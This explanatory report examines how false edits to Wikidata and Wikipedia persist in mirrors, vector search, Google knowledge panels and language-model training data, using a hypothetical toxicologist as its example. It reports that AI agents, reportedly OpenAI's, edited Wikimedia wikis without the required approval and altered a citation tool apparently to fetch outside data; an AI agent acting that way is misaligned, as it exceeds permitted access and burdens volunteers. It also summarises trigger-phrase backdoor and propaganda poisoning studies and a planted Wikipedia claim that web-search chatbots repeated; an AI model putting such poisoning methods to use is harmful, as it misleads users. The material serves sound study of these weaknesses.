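Companies often update the copied data in search panels, so a panel can pick up a brief error but should also lose it fairly soon. Outsiders can't check how soon, because Google publishes no record of when it corrects a panel. onyxdigital suggests that any company reusing data from a source like Wikipedia should publish how long its corrections take.

This delay existed before Google's panels. After editors corrected the hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler in September 2005, the false version stayed up for three more weeks on Answers.com and Reference.com, two sites that republished Wikipedia's articles. The hoax had been on Wikipedia since May, so a site that copied Wikipedia weekly would have copied it at least 14 times.

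Today's Wikidata mirrors vary widely in how often they update. OpenSanctions, a database of politicians and people under sanctions, lists a daily update for the data it takes from Wikidata, so a correction to a politician's item should reach it within about a day. Other mirrors are snapshots from a single date. *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (OpenLink Software, 2025) describes a searchable copy of about eight billion Wikidata triples from a November 2025 release. Later corrections on Wikidata won't reach that copy, so its users need a newer release to get them.

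Some copies have outlasted the files they came from. PyTorch-BigGraph's *Pre-trained embeddings* offers vectors computed from a Wikidata dump of 6 March 2019, which Wikidata's site no longer has. Someone who found a strange result in those vectors could still check an item's edit history, but couldn't download the dump from Wikidata to see the data used to compute them.

### Wikidata's vectors are newer than its documentation suggests

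In early August 2026, Wikidata still listed a September 2024 dump as the source of its public vectors. That seems to be out of date. *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a Wikimedia Phabricator request from researchers who use the data, reports that a build from a May 2026 snapshot arrived on 17 July. The download has grown from about 42 to 123 gigabytes, which fits with a new build. It's less certain that the live search service switched at the same time.

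If it did, near-duplicates have lost some of the disadvantage that the old date gave them, because a duplicate created in 2025 could now have a vector if it has a Wikipedia article. The new build would also have copied any errors on Wikidata in May. If Whitmoor's description called her a chemicals lobbyist that month, all her vectors would reflect that error until the next build, even if an editor fixed the description in June.

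The keyword search still uses live data. An outdated vector can lead a system to the wrong item or make it miss the right one, but a system that reaches Whitmoor's item will find her current employer if it fetches the item's latest statements, as Wikidata recommends. A developer who stores the item's text alongside its vector loses this protection.

According to The Verge Today, Philippe Saade, who leads the project, said that small edits barely matter to the search because a vector captures "a general idea of an item". That's reasonable for most searches, and it means a small false edit won't move a vector far. But when two records describe a toxicologist called Clara Whitmoor, a small difference could decide which ranks first.

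### What happens to an error in training data?

Wikipedia is in nearly every open collection of training text, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. Most people who build these collections download a dump and reduce it to plain text, which removes the date of each article's latest revision. To remove false edits later, a developer would have to compare the text with Wikipedia's edit history.

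Adding a newer copy of Wikipedia to training data doesn't remove older text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and searched for close matches in the training data of open models. One collection, RedPajamas, included an official Wikipedia dump from 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in it were earlier versions. Most had come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and deduplication software had missed them. The model trained on this collection best predicted the text of versions from mid-2019.

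The study shows how a model can train on a corrected article alongside several copies that contain the error. However, the models studied are old, and heavily edited articles have more versions than most.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a fixed number of malicious documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. It's much less clear whether a model would learn a false fact from so little text.

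The result is weak evidence about the error in Whitmoor's employer, though it is alarming for security. A false employer may have to compete with accurate text about her, whereas a rare trigger phrase has no established meaning in the rest of the training data. One edit also produces only one false document and its copies, which may total far fewer than 250.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text, with no trigger, that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. This shifted the models' preferences, but much of the shift disappeared after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to respond to requests. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

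Their lowest dose was 0.001% of the training text. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, that is about 520,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A sentence naming Whitmoor's employer has about ten. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studies how false statements change what a model treats as true, uses far higher doses, from 10% to 100% of the further training text. None of these experiments shows what a single false sentence would do.

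Much of the false text on the web also never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in training data. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. A false edit in an official Wikipedia dump is much more likely to reach training data, because developers choose that dump deliberately and some include it more than once. The Pile, an older training collection, included its Wikipedia dump three times.

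### When a copy becomes the source

Errors also last when other writers repeat them. Suppose a journalist reads that Whitmoor works for Veldane and repeats this in an article. An editor finds the article and cites it on Whitmoor's Wikidata item. The false statement now has a reference, and anyone who checks it will find a real news story that names Veldane. onyxdigital credits the cartoonist Randall Munroe with naming this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

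Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes a completely made-up Wikipedia biography of Alan MacMasters, supposedly the 19th-century inventor of the toaster. The biography had a photograph and a handful of citations, and it stayed up for more than a decade.

Correcting a circular error requires finding where the claim first appeared, because counting its sources will make it look well supported. Wikidata's editors can still use the news story as the source they need to keep the false employer on the item as a deprecated statement.

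The security writer Stoner deliberately created a false claim with the same kind of support. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, he describes inventing a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt!, announcing on a new website that he had won it, and citing that website in the game's Wikipedia article. Several chatbots with web search then named him as champion. The two sources agreed only because Stoner had written both. The edit stayed up from early 2025 until spring 2026, when editors removed it within minutes of his publishing the story.

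This is good evidence that a quiet false edit can survive for over a year and reach chatbots while it is live. But Stoner chose a subject with almost no other sources to contradict him, and the chatbots were searching the web, so their answers don't show that any model had memorised the claim.

### Has a model repeated an edit after its removal?

There seems to be no documented case of a wrong identification outlasting its correction, whether from the Altman hoax or any other edit. Stoner wrote that any model trained on the old Wikipedia text would keep his title permanently, but he reported no test of this.

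The lack of evidence on Altman is only weakly reassuring, because an error that lasted 41 minutes would seldom get into a dump. Stoner's edit is a better test because it lasted long enough to appear in more than a year of official Wikipedia dumps. Researchers could ask newer models about the championship with web search turned off, but a denial would be hard to interpret because those models may also have trained on Stoner's confession. Long-lived false edits that nobody wrote about would make cleaner tests, and researchers could look for them in the edit histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata.

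A journal's retraction, like the correction of a wrong identification, may not reach every copy. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 studies that were retracted or otherwise in doubt, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model was small and is now old, and it may have left out retractions because the question was about quality. Still, the study shows that a model's answers can omit a public correction.

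### Can further training remove a false fact?

Leaving the false statements out of later training may not be enough to remove their effect. Tian and Rizoiu took a model that had learned false capitals and trained it for 2,048 more rounds on text that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of prompts it answered with a false capital first rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean text did weaken their trigger, but slowly.

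Training on the true facts worked much better for direct questions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu first trained models on false capitals in place of the true ones. After 2,048 rounds of corrective training, the models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet the program that relied on their answers in the guessing game picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It picked the right city 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same corrective training but had never learned the false capitals.

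The old falsehood had mostly gone, since the program chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, but the program was still broadly unable to answer the game's questions. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements next to the false ones, as the web often does. In that version, accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after. These results come from three runs with one model, so they show that a correction can fail in this way, but not how often.

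Checking only for the false value can also miss what a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Of the trained models' 36 answers, 15 contained the claim that people had been arrested for arson, but only seven of those 15 gave the figure 183. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed the other eight.

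The same could happen with Whitmoor. A model might stop naming Veldane as her employer but still describe her as an industry scientist, and a test that searched its answers for "Veldane" would find nothing wrong.

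## How well does Wikidata catch false edits?

Copies of Wikidata can keep a false statement after editors have removed it from Wikidata itself, so it matters how soon editors catch it. Wikidata has several safeguards, but most work only after an edit goes live. They probably catch most crude vandalism, but nobody knows how many believable false statements get through, because those that no editor notices aren't counted.

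### Checks before an edit goes live

Suppose someone tries to change Clara Whitmoor's employer from the Harrow Bay Institute to Veldane Chemicals. The software first checks whether that person may edit her item. Administrators can protect an item so that only established accounts can change it, but they mostly do this for items that many pages use or that vandals keep targeting. Whitmoor is a little-known toxicologist, so her item would almost certainly be open to everyone, and she has no special control over it.

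When the person saves the edit, the software runs it through filters, which are rules that volunteers write to catch familiar kinds of abuse, such as a new account emptying an item or typing insults into a description. A filter can block the edit, warn the person, or tag the edit for others to review. A change from one real employer to another wouldn't trigger a filter unless somebody had already written a rule about Veldane.

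Wikidata also has property constraints, which are rules for a property's values. For example, an employer should be a person or an organisation, and a human should have only one date of birth. If an edit breaks a constraint, the software usually saves it anyway and shows editors a warning. The constraints would flag "Despacito" as Whitmoor's employer but would not flag Veldane as his employer. They are more useful against a careless near-duplicate item. Each number in VIAF, the libraries' shared catalogue of names, should appear on only one item, so a second Whitmoor with the same number would show up in a list of violations.

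### How many edits do people check?

Volunteers called patrollers look through recent edits and mark the ones they have checked. They can skip most edits, because the software automatically marks those by bots, administrators and other trusted editors as patrolled. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, a developers' discussion from June 2026, puts the share of auto-patrolled edits at 97.3%.

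The remaining 2.7% still leaves about 12,000 to 23,000 edits a day that need a human check. The lower estimate assumes about five edits a second, the average in a five-minute sample in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. The higher one assumes about ten, the rate given by Trokhymovych and colleagues. By May 2025, people and bots had made 2.35 billion edits, according to Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects. Wikidata has only about one active volunteer for every 5,000 items, and only some volunteers patrol edits.

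Editors on Wikipedia provide a second check. When someone changes a Wikidata item that a Wikipedia article uses, the change can also appear in that Wikipedia's list of recent changes. The developer who started the June discussion took a random sample from two of these lists:

| Wikipedia | Edits in sample | Auto-patrolled | Checked by a patroller | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 998 | 963 | 17 | 18 |
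| French | 1,000 | 958 | 8 | 34 |

Of the edits that needed a check, patrollers had marked about half in the English sample and a fifth in the French one. These are very small numbers. Patrollers may have reached some of the edits later, and an editor can look at an edit without marking it. But all of these edits affected pages on a large Wikipedia, so I expect items without an article to get even less attention.

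The developer wanted Wikidata to stop sending auto-patrolled edits to other wikis, which would cut the flow to about 3% of its present size and make suspicious edits easier to see. The change would also hide mistakes by bots and trusted editors, who can confuse two people named Clara Whitmoor. The developer accepted that such mistakes happen but thought the volume of harmless edits was a bigger problem.

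### How software decides which edits look suspicious

Patrollers can't read every edit in the queue with equal care, so software scores each one and they can start with the worst. Wikidata's long-standing scoring system is ORES, which the Wikimedia Foundation developed in 2016. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) presents the research behind it. ORES relies mostly on facts about the editor and the edit, such as whether the editor has an account. It makes only a few checks on the content, such as whether an edit changes someone's gender, date of birth or English label.

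Graph2Text, the newer detector from Trokhymovych and colleagues, also reads what changed. It works in three steps:

1. Software compares the item before and after the edit and writes each difference as text. It replaces Q-numbers with English labels and adds a prefix that marks the difference as an addition, a removal or a change. The false edit to Whitmoor's item would become something like "change: Clara Whitmoor, employer, Harrow Bay Institute, Veldane Chemicals".
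2. A small language model trained on about 100 languages scores each difference separately, and the software averages the scores.
3. A second model combines the result with facts about the editor and the edit, such as the account's age and the time since the item's previous edit. It then estimates the probability that somebody will revert the edit.

The researchers collected edits that people made through Wikidata's ordinary interface between September 2021 and September 2023. They kept every reverted edit and a random sample of the rest, then removed reverts that were poor evidence of vandalism, which left 4.8 million edits. They trained the system on the first 21 months and tested it on the last three.

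The main measure was AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen bad edit a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Graph2Text had an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect system.

Of 1,000 test edits, about 62 were later reverted. To find 61 of them, a patroller using Graph2Text would have to review the 290 edits with the highest scores, compared with 550 using ORES. Finding 56 would take only 90 edits with Graph2Text, and between 110 and 180 with ORES and two simpler models that the researchers trained. Graph2Text therefore helps most when patrollers want to catch nearly every bad edit, and its lead is smaller when they have time to check only the edits with the highest scores.

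Editors sometimes revert good edits and overlook bad ones, so the researchers also asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits. The editor gave a clear verdict on 755 of them. On those, Graph2Text's AUC was 0.932, and ORES's was between 0.88 and 0.89.

### Is anyone using Graph2Text?

Graph2Text, which scores how risky an edit looks, has been running on Wikimedia's production servers since November 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*. Wikimedia Enterprise requested this because it wanted the scores for a Wikidata product it was due to release by January 2026. A company that buys the data could therefore check an edit's score before using it, though Wikidata's own patrollers may not be using the scores.

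The engineers' first version had an AUC of 0.899 on the expert's verdicts, noticeably worse than the 0.934 the researchers' own model got on the same edits. Most seriously, the software often failed to turn identifiers into names, including the name of the item itself. After the engineers fixed this and some smaller errors, their version matched the researchers' score.

Since July 2026, anyone has also been able to follow a public stream of Graph2Text's scores for new Wikidata edits. Developers can use it to build patrolling tools, but neither deployment record mentions adding the scores to Wikidata's own patrolling pages. According to the paper, the model would first need more testing with editors and a community discussion.

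A program could also automatically revert the edits with the highest risk scores. Some Wikipedias use a tool called Automoderator to do this. Developers on Wikimedia Phabricator have proposed testing whether it would work on Wikidata, and noted that they would also need to find out whether the community wanted it. Automatic reverts would remove obvious vandalism sooner, so fewer false values would get into copies of Wikidata, but they would not remove false edits with low risk scores.

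### Why a believable lie may get a low score

Graph2Text learned to recognise vandalism from training data that labelled an edit bad if somebody had reverted it and good otherwise. "99% of vandalism" therefore means 99% of the edits that somebody later reverted. If a few hundred false employers went unnoticed between 2021 and 2023, the model would have learned from them as examples of good edits. If it gave one of them a high score in the test, the researchers would have counted that as a false alarm.

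The text that the model reads doesn't help much either. A language model could learn to recognise odd values, such as "Despacito" for a national anthem, but it isn't odd for a toxicologist to work for a chemicals company. Finding out that Whitmoor doesn't work for one requires checking her institute's staff page, and Graph2Text doesn't consult outside sources.

People have the same difficulty. The experienced editor couldn't decide on 245 of the 1,000 edits. That share may be lower in normal editing, because the sample contained a far higher proportion of suspicious edits. But the researchers left the undecided edits out of the test, and a plausible change of employer is the sort of edit that would end up among them.

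Their other filters may have removed some relevant cases too. They dropped edits that people had reverted themselves, and all edits from "edit wars", in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. Together, these made up 57.7% of the reverted edits. Excluding edit wars was sensible because about half of the reverts in them undo good edits. But someone who keeps restoring a false employer also starts an edit war, so the test provides little evidence about determined attackers.

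Editors reverted 11% of edits that added something, 29% of edits that changed an existing value and 35% of edits that removed one. The way the researchers built the dataset inflates all three figures, but the order is probably right. The low rate for additions could mean that people seldom add false statements or that editors seldom notice them, and it isn't possible to tell which from reverts alone. The researchers also say that their software should be extended to cover changes in qualifiers and ranks. That would matter for false bindings, because a new rank can change which employer a system reads.

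In this dataset, vandalism of text in languages other than English survived more than twice as long as vandalism of English text. Graph2Text beat ORES in both groups, but its lead was much larger in English. A false German description of Whitmoor would therefore probably last longer than a false English one, and Wikidata's vector database has separate vectors for German.

Wikidata items about people attract more vandalism than other items, with a revert rate 46% higher, but every system in the test did better on them.

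### What does this cost new editors?

A system that counts a new account as a warning sign will flag many honest beginners. Earlier research found that newcomers whose edits are reverted are more likely to leave. This can harm Wikidata in the long run, because it needs new people to check its items.

Trokhymovych and colleagues measured how much more often each system flagged edits by people without accounts than edits by registered users. They also compared new registered users with experienced ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that a system flagged both groups' edits equally often.

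| System | No account, compared with registered | New, compared with experienced |
|---|---|---|
| ORES | 5.69 | 1.37 |
| Editor and edit facts only | 4.09 | 1.15 |
| Content only | 2.07 | 1.08 |
| Graph2Text | 4.43 | 1.24 |

People without accounts vandalise more often, so even a perfect detector would have a ratio above 1. The researchers therefore also compared each system's accuracy across groups. ORES's AUC differed by 0.193 between new and experienced users, and Graph2Text's by 0.096. Graph2Text is fairer than ORES on all these measures, but a beginner's edit is still more likely to get a high score than an experienced editor's.

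The version that looked only at content was by far the fairest. The researchers chose Graph2Text anyway because it found more vandalism and also works when there is no content to read. That's a reasonable choice for catching pranks, which often come from people without accounts. It's a worse choice for catching a believable false employer, because the content offers few clues and the score depends more on who made the edit. An honest newcomer who updates Whitmoor's job could easily seem more suspicious than a dishonest editor with a long record.

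### Reverting edits and deleting items

A patroller who finds a false edit can restore the previous version in a few clicks. The false value stays in the item's public history, which helps anyone who later needs to work out what a copy of the item contained.

A near-duplicate needs different treatment, because there is no good version to restore. Administrators can delete an item that doesn't meet Wikidata's notability policy. An item qualifies if it has a page on Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site, if serious public sources describe the entity, or if other items need it. Deletion works against items about invented people, but less well against a second Clara Whitmoor, because sources about the real toxicologist would seem to support the fake item too. Editors would have to recognise that both items are meant to describe the same woman, and check the false one before merging them.

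The policy dates from 2013, and editors are now rewriting it. A Wikidata newsletter announced a first round of comments in January 2026. A March newsletter, posted on Wikidata's *User talk:Legoktm* (2026), announced a second round, which asked whether an essay on self-promotion should become official policy. A stricter rule would make it easier to delete items people create to advertise themselves, but someone would still have to find those items.

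### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

All these safeguards depend on volunteers keeping up with the people and bots who edit. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published a statement about AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. The foundation had looked for these agents after reports of similar activity on other sites.

*Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes Wikimedia's statement, reports that OpenAI agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without the community approval that bots need. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, where people practise editing, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. Wikimedia thinks the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites, and called these edits "potentially malicious". Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports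 that OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

The edits that Wikimedia described weren't entity-graph spoofing, because none of them attached a name to the wrong person, employer or claim. The foundation also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its data.

The agents also crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and on Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Wikimedia says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

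Other traffic may also have been to blame. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) records that scrapers were overloading the service on 7 May, six days before the outage report, but doesn't identify who ran them. Engineers limited the scrapers' requests and fewer queries timed out, but the servers in one data centre kept falling further behind.

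Delays like this matter for false edits even when the traffic only reads data. If an editor had removed Veldane from Whitmoor's item that morning, a server 20 hours behind would still have listed Veldane as her employer that evening. An application that queried the server would have received the old error even though it was using Wikidata's live service, as developers should.

The edits show that Wikidata can't rely on operators to declare their bots. Wikimedia had to investigate to find these agents. In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, Muncaster (2026) quotes its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, on "the difficulty and effort involved". The foundation also warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale".

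A single program making an edit every ten seconds could strain the patrollers, adding 8,640 edits a day to a queue of perhaps 12,000 to 23,000. Filters and limits on how fast new accounts can edit should stop the crudest attempts. Graph2Text could help sort the rest, but it was trained on edits that people made through the ordinary editing interface, and nobody has published a test of how well it scores edits by AI agents.

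## What does claiming an entity protect?

When patrollers miss a false edit, the person it describes may be the first to notice. Some platforms let that person claim their entity by proving who they are, and then suggest changes to the record. The platform considers a claimant's suggestions sooner, but it still decides what the record contains.

### Claiming a panel on Google

Suppose Google's knowledge panel for the toxicologist Clara Whitmoor names Veldane Chemicals as her employer. According to Google, she would claim the panel as follows:

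1. She signs in to a Google account, searches for her name and finds the panel.
2. She clicks "Claim this knowledge panel", if the panel has that button. Some don't.
3. She signs in to an official site or profile that Google lists for her. This can be a YouTube, Facebook or Twitter account, or a website registered with Search Console, Google's tool for site owners.
4. If Google can't find any such site or profile, it asks her for more information.

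Google therefore mainly checks whether she controls an account it already associates with the entity. Once verified, she can also give others access, such as her institute's press officer.

Google's *Submit feedback on content about you* describes the next steps. Whitmoor clicks the edit button beside her employer, describes the error, and links to public pages that support the correction, such as Harrow Bay's staff page. Google compares her suggestion with other public information on the web, usually within a few days, and emails her the result. If Google accepts the change, it updates the Knowledge Graph. AI Mode takes facts from the graph, so its answers could also reflect the correction.

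Google can refuse a change that it can't verify. Google's *About knowledge panels* calls the people in panels "self-authoritative", but in practice Whitmoor's word isn't enough unless other sources support it. This is a reasonable precaution against false claims, but it could work against her if several websites have copied the false employer from Wikidata, because the copies would look like independent evidence.

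She can ask Google to hide her date of birth or marital status, and Google can correct links to her social media profiles directly. But she can't write her own subtitle, the short phrase under her name, or edit the panel's description. To change the description, she has to ask the source it came from. If the source refuses and she has strong evidence, Google may remove the description, which usually leaves the panel without one.

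She also can't use a claim to get a panel in the first place. Google's software controls when panels appear, and its staff don't create or delete them by hand. Some firms sell "knowledge panel creation", but as *Entity Grounding and the Knowledge Graph* points out, they can only work on the public information that Google might use, and can't guarantee a panel.

Google's help pages don't mention any way to lock a field after a correction. Panels keep updating as information on the web changes, and Google doesn't explain whether an accepted correction takes priority over newer data, so Veldane could come back. A review that takes days is also too slow for a short-lived hoax like the false claim that Sam Altman had died. Claiming is more useful against an error that attracts little attention and would otherwise last for months.

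The correction also applies only to Google's data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to use Google's graph, so Whitmoor would have to complain to each company separately.

### Nobody owns a Wikidata item

Wikidata has no equivalent of claiming. Whitmoor can edit her own item, but her edit has no more authority than a stranger's.

She would also have a conflict of interest. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline tells people not to edit "in your own interests", but it covers only the English Wikipedia. Wikidata's rules are less settled. Its proposed verifiability policy, which the community hasn't adopted, refers editors to a separate discussion about conflicts of interest.

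Whitmoor's safest course is to find a published source and ask somebody else to make the edit. The proposed policy accepts web pages from organisations, so the staff page would qualify. It also accepts self-published pages for facts about their authors, if the information is clearly not self-serving. She could post the link on her item's talk page, state who she is, and ask for a correction. Few people are likely to watch the talk page of a little-known toxicologist, so she might get a quicker reply on Project Chat, Wikidata's general discussion page, or by emailing the volunteers.

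The proposed policy requires anyone who restores Veldane afterwards to supply a source. That helps against an invented job but much less against one a newspaper has reported. Wiki Education's *Some data ethics*, part of a course for new Wikidata editors, teaches that people may add a cited fact even if others disagree with the source. Whitmoor couldn't get the statement removed just by denying it. She would do better to get a correction from the newspaper first, then ask Wikidata's editors to mark the statement as deprecated and cite the correction.

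Requests to volunteers sometimes work. *Conflict between notably to Wikidata and notably to NSI* is an online discussion about Befree, a chain with 222 shops whose Wikidata item an administrator had deleted to tidy up the database. Another administrator restored the item on request. The deletion had left the database open to a duplicate, and by then the chain also had a newer item, so a volunteer merged the two.

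### Does a verified identifier help?

Outside registries also issue identifiers for people and organisations, and editors often copy these into Wikidata. The checks behind them vary a lot.

ORCID gives researchers a 16-character identifier when they register with a name and an email address, but doesn't verify their identity first. Each entry in an ORCID record shows who added it. If Whitmoor enters her own job, she is listed as the source, whereas the institute is listed if Harrow Bay adds the job through its own connection to ORCID. An impostor could easily register as Clara Whitmoor, but would find it much harder to get Harrow Bay to confirm the job.

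The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to identify companies and other organisations. Before assigning one, issuers compare the applicant's legal name, address and registration number with an official source, such as a company register. The organisation has to renew the record every year, or it shows as lapsed in the public database. The organisation also has to report its parent companies or give a reason for not doing so.

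Neither registry's checks apply in Wikidata, where an editor can enter an identifier like any other value. Wikidata's constraints can flag an identifier that is in the wrong format or appears on two items, but they can't detect a genuine one on the wrong item.

Suppose somebody adds the real Whitmoor's ORCID identifier to a near-duplicate of her item. If her own item has no ORCID identifier, the addition violates no constraints, and the near-duplicate looks better documented than the original. The registry's checks help only if a person or program looks up the identifier in the registry and compares the registry's record with the item.

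### How claiming works against each kind of spoofing

Claiming an entity helps most against a field edit, as long as the false value appears in the panel. Whitmoor can see that the panel lists the wrong employer, and she has a public page to prove it. But if the error came from Wikidata, fixing Google's copy leaves the original in place for other companies to read.

A false link is harder for her to fix. If somebody has recorded Veldane as Harrow Bay's parent organisation, her claim doesn't cover the institute's panel, so she can only send feedback as an ordinary user. The institute's representative could claim that panel and ask for a correction. If Harrow Bay has an LEI, its LEI record could help expose the false parent. However, the LEI database only covers parents that include an organisation in their consolidated accounts, so it doesn't record every kind of control.

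Claiming offers little protection against a near-duplicate. Whitmoor's claim covers one panel, and nothing in Google's instructions suggests that claiming it would remove a second record about her. She would have to find and report that record. Google's support team does handle panels that mix up two people with similar names, which would help if the lobbyist's details had appeared on the toxicologist's panel.

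Whitmoor could ask Wikidata's editors to delete or merge the near-duplicate. Until they did, a chatbot comparing the two items couldn't tell which one she recognised as hers, because Wikidata doesn't record that.

### Could an impostor claim the panel?

An impostor would normally need to control one of the profiles that Google associates with the entity. Someone who broke into Whitmoor's YouTube account might therefore be able to claim her panel. A matching error could cause the same problem without a break-in. If Google had listed the lobbyist's Facebook page on the toxicologist's panel, the lobbyist could pass the check, perhaps without realising that the panel was about someone else.

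When someone tries to claim a panel that is already claimed, Google emails the current managers and asks whether they will add the newcomer. If they don't reply within three business days, the panel can be claimed again. This helps a person whose former agent still holds the claim. But a genuine owner could also lose control of the panel by missing an email, though the next claimant would presumably still have to prove their identity.

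There seems to be no well-documented case of an impostor claiming a knowledge panel and using it to insert false facts. Even if an impostor did claim one, Google would still compare the facts they suggested with other public information.

Impostors have had more success with listings for local businesses, which people claim through a separate Google process. In 2014, the network engineer Bryan Seely created false Google Maps listings for offices of the FBI and the US Secret Service. The phone numbers forwarded callers to the real offices while he recorded the calls. Seely wanted to expose the weakness and reported it himself. His listings resembled near-duplicates, and they worked because Google didn't establish at the time that he represented either agency. Google has since changed its checks, so the case doesn't show how easy this would be today.

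### People with nothing to claim

A person without a panel has nothing to claim, but Google may still have a record of them. *Entity Grounding and the Knowledge Graph* explains that whether a panel appears can depend on the search, the user's location and Google's confidence. The graph could therefore list a false employer for Whitmoor, and AI Mode might use it, even if she has no panel to correct. She could look for a record with Google's Knowledge Graph Search API, a tool for developers. If she found nothing, a record could still exist, because Google doesn't guarantee that the tool covers everything its live search uses.

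Less famous people also get less help from volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Resolution* on biographies of living people acknowledges that articles about marginally known people are often neglected and improve slowly, if at all. People with no article have no page for volunteers to correct. onyxdigital imagines an ordinary South African whose panel wrongly reports their death. They might find out when a relative rings or a bank declines a payment, and they would have no press office to get the error fixed.

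Claiming therefore works best for people who already have a panel, official profiles and published sources about them, while others may have to rely on the law.

### Is there a legal right to a correction?

Article 16 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". The UK's version contains the same right, so Whitmoor, who is British, could use it. The right covers only living people, so Harrow Bay couldn't use it to remove a false parent organisation.

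Under Article 19, a company that corrects personal data must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This could help with copies supplied to known customers, but would be much less useful for a public database that anyone can download anonymously.

Complaints about chatbots have tested these rights, so far without a clear result. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI had told him it couldn't prevent the error. That defence concerns facts a model produces from memory, which are hard to isolate. It would be much less convincing for a false employer in a knowledge base, where the operator can change a single field.

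noyb's next complaint concerned a far more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. As the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* recounts, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it easier to connect the invented crime to him. There is no evidence that a false record in a knowledge base caused it.

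OpenAI later updated the model, but noyb wants regulators to order it to delete the false output and adjust the model to prevent such errors. The group filed its complaint in Norway in March 2025, and Ireland's regulator then took over. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the regulator was still handling the case in October 2026. Jansen argues that whether a false answer counts as personal data depends on whether it looks factual or fictional. By that test, "Clara Whitmoor works for Veldane Chemicals" would almost certainly count.

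Regulators have had little success penalising AI companies under the GDPR. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several violations, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The regulator had opened the case itself, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when one person asks for a correction.

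No court or regulator seems to have published a decision applying Article 16 to a knowledge panel. The closest precedent is probably a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case against Google. It held that a search engine must remove a link from the results for a person's name if the person shows that a significant part of the linked information is manifestly inaccurate. The person must supply the evidence, and the search engine doesn't have to investigate. Whitmoor's staff page would be good evidence. The ruling concerned links and thumbnails, whereas a panel states the false fact on Google's own page, which arguably gives her a stronger case.

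In the United States, people have mostly sued for defamation, which requires more than showing that a statement is wrong. Jeffery Battle's suit over Bing's summary went to arbitration. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Whitmoor might face a similar obstacle, and naming the wrong employer may not be damaging enough to count as defamation.

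South Africa's data protection law includes a right to correction, but onyxdigital found no case that tested it against a knowledge panel. It is also unclear whether the law makes Google responsible for the information in its panels about South Africans.

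## Do sameAs links protect an identity?

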